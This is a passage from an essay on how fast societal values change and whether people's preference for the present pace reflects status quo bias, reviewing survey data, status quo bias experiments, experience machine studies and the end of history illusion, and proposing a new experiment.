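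Whether this counts as value change depends on whether AI systems have values. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said that people had made ChatGPT care about Star Trek and Star Wars, and Grace replied that it could briefly pretend to care. He expects later AIs to care about such things sincerely and to carry on old human arguments, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle. But the benefit claimant has reason to object whichever of them is right, because the weight the system gives to hunger affects her either way. The values that matter for her are the ones her society acts on, and AI could change those much faster than the surveys have ever recorded.

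### Whether there is one present rate

The rates for separate attitudes differ so much that it is hard to see what a single number would describe:

| View among Americans | Period | Change in points | Points per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex couples should have the right to marry | 1988–2016 | +47.6 | +1.7 | Rosenfeld |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 2023–2026 | −6 | −2.0 | 560 The Answer |
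| A poor woman should be able to get a legal abortion | 1972–2016 | −5.0 | −0.1 | Rosenfeld |
| The US should have stayed out of Vietnam | 1964–1972 | +34.4 | +4.3 | Rosenfeld |

An average of many such figures, ignoring their signs, would depend on which questions the surveys asked. If 99 attitudes don't change and one moves by two points a year, the average is 0.02 points a year. That will seem far too low to a man whose marriage depends on the attitude that moved. He could give that attitude more weight, but then he is deciding which values matter most, and people who disagree about that will calculate different rates from the same data.

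Values change at different rates depending on the attitude, the country and the year, so the reversal test has no single present rate to use. This makes keeping the present pace harder to defend. Someone who wants every attitude to go on changing exactly as fast as it does now needs a reason why attitudes to abortion should hardly move while attitudes to same-sex marriage move quickly, and another reason for each of the other attitudes. Someone who wants to keep only the average rate would have to be equally content if those two attitudes swapped speeds.

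Her best reply is probably that she was never defending a particular speed of change. She may think that people are about as responsive to new information and arguments as they should be. On this view, they changed their minds about same-sex marriage because they learned something new about their friends and relatives, while most learned nothing comparable about abortion. The same level of responsiveness could then explain both rates of change. But the surveys don't show that it does, because an attitude could hardly move for 44 years either because people heard no good new arguments or because they heard some and ignored them.

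## Whether people's judgements about the speed of change are biased

Someone who wants values to keep changing at the present pace but can't explain why isn't necessarily biased. The more often people favour an arrangement only because it already exists, the more reason there is to suspect her of bias. Experimenters have measured how often people do this when making other kinds of choice.

### Favouring what is already there

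The best-known experiments are by two economists. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one problem, a national commission has to divide its budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. Some students saw four possible divisions on an equal footing. Others read that one of the four was the current division, and could keep it or change it. This is how many chose each division:

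| Cars–highways | No division is current | This division is current | Another division is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 21% | 37% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 39% | 54% | 28% |

A student who likes 70–30 best, whatever the commission does now, will keep the current division in only one of the four versions that include a current division. If nobody were biased, the percentages in the third column would add up to about 100. They add up to 175, although only 19 to 48 students saw each of these versions, so the individual figures are rough.

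Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the results of all the problems of this type. They estimated that if a share x of people choose an option when no option is the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83x choose it when it is the status quo. With four equally popular options, x is 0.25, and about 0.38 choose the status quo. So about a third of the people who choose the status quo in that case do so only because it is the status quo.

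They also found less bias when people had a stronger preference. Many people have strong views about cruelty or marriage but have never thought about how fast values should change, so they may be more biased about the pace than about the values.

In one problem, students had to choose a quantity, and the speed of value change is also a quantity. They played a water commissioner deciding how much water a town should get in a drought. Depending on the version, they read that the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. Their own allocations averaged 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Raising the baseline by 200,000 acre-feet therefore raised the average allocation by 47,000, nearly a quarter of that increase.

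Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the other problems with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They registered their plans before collecting the data. They found the bias again for the highway budget, investments and job offers, but not consistently for the colour of a new car. The original result about car colours is therefore weaker evidence that Cohen's conservatism is a bias.

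Xiao and colleagues suggest that choices about colour may be different because changing colour is almost no trouble and people know exactly what they will get. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may imagine having to move house and make new friends, even if the problem doesn't mention this. If so, some of the apparent bias is ordinary caution. Changing how fast a society's values change is more like changing jobs than changing colours, so people who resist it may be cautious as well as biased.

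Xiao and colleagues summarise another explanation, which the psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall helped to develop. People often assume without much thought that a thing is good because it exists (the existence bias) or because it has existed for a long time (the longevity bias). These biases seem more likely to favour old values than the present pace of change. Both favour a custom that has lasted for centuries, whereas the pace may have been different only ten years ago. Someone with a strong longevity bias might therefore want values to change more slowly, in which case the reversal test would miss her bias.

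### Starting from the other side

The students had no real attachment to a highway budget. Other experiments have asked people to imagine a different starting point for their whole lives.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers concluded that people value contact with reality and not just pleasant experiences. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

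This differs slightly from Bostrom and Ord's test, which keeps the starting point and reverses the direction of change. The EA Forum's entry on the subject describes an alternative that swaps the starting point and the destination. For example, someone deciding whether to move to a new city can imagine that she already lives there and ask whether she would move to her current city.

The philosopher Dan Weijers compared De Brigard's results with his own in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When Weijers gave 79 students Nozick's original choice, 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. When De Brigard told people that their real lives were worse than the simulation, only 3 of 24 preferred reality. That comparison is weak evidence about status quo bias, because people had an obvious reason to avoid a bad life. In a more useful version, De Brigard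 said that real life was quite unlike the life they knew, without describing it as better or worse, and 59 percent chose to stay in the simulation. However, the two philosophers used different groups of students and different stories.

In a 2011 experiment, Weijers also changed the status quo while keeping most of the story the same. He asked students whether a stranger called Boris should connect to the machine. When neither life was Boris's status quo, 75 of 124 said yes, compared with 45 of 93 in the ordinary version. A difference at least this large (12 percentage points) in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Weijers had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to plug in. The experiment suggests that the bias exists but accounts for only part of the refusal.

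Another philosopher, Basil Smith, criticised De Brigard's small samples and pointed out that people who leave the simulation lose everyone they know. In Smith's own survey, which emphasised having to start a new life, 71 percent chose to stay. *Experience machine experiments* reports his argument that wanting to keep one's relationships may be a rational motive. Nebel would agree, since he thinks Job had reason to want his first children back. Weijers accepts that this motive may have inflated De Brigard's result but thinks some status quo bias remains. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may also dislike risk.

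Someone who opposes doubling the pace of value change can likewise imagine that she grew up in a society whose values changed twice as fast, and ask whether she would want to halve the pace. If she wouldn't, her opposition probably depends partly on her starting point. But Smith's objection applies here too. In that society, her friendships and profession might have developed to suit the faster pace, and she could reasonably want to protect them.

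### The end of history illusion

People may find it hard to imagine a different pace of value change if they expect their own values to stay much the same. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages wrongly expect this. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television show and asked them to rate the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Half then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the others predicted how they would rate them ten years later.

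The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for instance, with the memories of 40-year-olds, so that both covered the same stage of life. People predicted less change in their values than people ten years older remembered. The effect was larger for values than for personality, with standardised coefficients of −0.46 and −0.14. It shrank with age but was still present among people over 50.

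Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes. People tend to think their own values are admirable, so they may be reluctant to imagine giving them up. They may also find future changes hard to imagine and conclude that such changes are unlikely.

But someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction, as Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*. Suppose a man rates tradition at 4 and thinks he is equally likely to rate it at 2 or 6 in ten years. His best single prediction is 4, which the researchers would record as no change, although he is certain he will change by 2 points.

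Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar objection to another part of the study, about preferences for things like food and music. If each of five preferences has a 40 percent chance of changing, a person should predict that each will stay the same. Yet if the changes are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will change.

One can avoid this problem by asking people how much they expect to change, without asking in what way. Guo and Spina (2019) did this for values in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*. On a scale from 1 to 7, British students said their values had changed by 5.1 over the past ten years and would change by 3.8 over the next ten. Many of these students had been children ten years earlier, so they may have been right to expect less change in the future. But Chinese students in Macau,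 who were even younger on average, gave 4.7 for both. Guo and Spina think this is because Chinese people see the past as closer to the present. Whatever the cause, a finding about Western adults may not hold for everyone.

Jarrett's other main criticism is that Quoidbach and colleagues had no record of how much anyone's values had really changed, so people may overestimate past change instead of underestimating future change. For personality, the researchers compared their results with a separate American survey that had questioned the same people twice, about ten years apart, and the change people remembered was close to the change in that survey. They had no such comparison for values.

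*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. Across measures of personality, values and general knowledge, students underestimated both future and past change, and future change somewhat more. They underestimated future change by 0.72 standard deviations, but the gap between the change they predicted and the change they later remembered was small, at 0.18.

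This may exaggerate how wrong the predictions were. A person who answers a little carelessly on two occasions will seem to have changed even if she hasn't. But she gives her prediction in the same sitting as her current rating, so she can easily keep those two consistent. Answers to one of the personality measures correlated at only about 0.8 over two weeks. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in adults' attitudes don't last, so someone who expects little lasting change in her values could be largely right.

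Evidence on life satisfaction is also mixed. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three rounds of interviews with 2,390 Americans and found that 38 percent correctly predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 26 percent expected too much change and 36 percent too little. Harris and Busseri count this against the illusion, because most people were either accurate or expected too much change. But more of those who were wrong expected too little change than too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) disputed Harris and Busseri's conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. Either way, a person can become happier or unhappier without changing her values.

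### Picturing moral change

Jarrett wondered whether people would make the same mistake about human culture in general. The experiments don't answer this question, because the participants were answering questions about themselves. Someone could expect her own values to stay the same but her grandchildren's to be very different.

If people underestimate future moral change, their answers to the reversal test are harder to interpret. Suppose a woman remembers changing her mind about six moral questions in the past ten years but expects to change it about only two in the next ten. When she says the present pace is about right, she may be picturing two changes. She would then seem to defend the present pace while actually wanting a slower one. A questioner can reduce this confusion by describing what changed during a particular decade and asking whether she wants as much change in the next one.

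People also seem to expect future change to be better than it turns out to be. On average, the students whom Molouki and colleagues followed predicted more improvement than took place, mainly because they overlooked that they might get worse. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, found something similar in their first study, of 124 British students. Those who rated both kinds of value expected to care more about helpfulness and equality in future, and also more about wealth and power. In reality, when people come to care more about one of these groups of values, they usually care less about the other.

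Someone who pictures the future in this way may welcome faster moral change because she imagines gaining new concerns without losing any old ones. But if she thinks her values have already reached their final form, further change may seem pointless or harmful to her. These mistakes have opposite effects, so we can't tell from the experiments whether she is likely to want too much change or too little.

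### A proposed experiment

None of these experiments measured how fast people think values should change. A new experiment, proposed below, could do so using the design of the water problem.

Researchers would randomly divide people into three groups and ask each group to imagine a country where the majority changes its mind about 2, 6 or 10 of every hundred moral questions each decade. Everyone would read the same description of the mixture of good, bad and disputed changes, then say what rate would be best. If the three groups gave the same average answer, there would be no sign of bias. If their averages were 4, 5 and 6, raising the imagined rate by 8 would have raised the preferred rate by 2, a quarter as much, which is close to the result for water.

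The researchers could also give everyone the reversal test. A person who thinks there is one best rate, and isn't influenced by the baseline, will reject both slightly faster and slightly slower change in at most one of the three countries. So the shares of people who reject both in each of the three groups should add up to no more than 100 percent, apart from chance variation. If half of each group rejected both, the total would be 150 percent, which would mean that the baseline had influenced some people's preferences.

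But people might have a good reason to follow it. If a country has survived with a certain rate of change, that is some evidence that the rate is tolerable. Suppose a woman would choose m without being told a baseline, and treats the baseline b as evidence with weight k. Her new answer is

(1 − k)m + kb.

If she trusts her own judgement three times as much as the baseline, k is a quarter, and raising b by 8 raises her answer by 2. A biased person might shift by the same amount, so we can't tell from the size of the shift whether she is biased. The number might also act as an anchor, meaning that people start from any figure they have just heard and don't move far enough from it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought anchoring helped explain the water result.

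A better version would give everybody the same information. Each person would read about two countries, one where values change slowly and one where they change quickly, with the same facts about how life goes in each. The researchers would randomly assign each person one of the countries as her home and vary the order of the descriptions. They would then ask her to recommend a rate of change for a third country that settlers from both are about to found. Since everyone has seen both rates and neither country's institutions need to change, information, anchoring and transition costs should affect both groups alike. If people from the fast country still recommended a higher rate than people from the slow one, they would probably be favouring what they were used to.

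If the two groups gave the same answer, however, this would be weaker evidence that people are unbiased, because someone who has imagined a country for ten minutes has had little time to get used to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected more status quo bias in real decisions than in their questionnaires, partly because people have often lived with the existing arrangement for years. Everyone who judges the real pace of value change has lived with that pace too.
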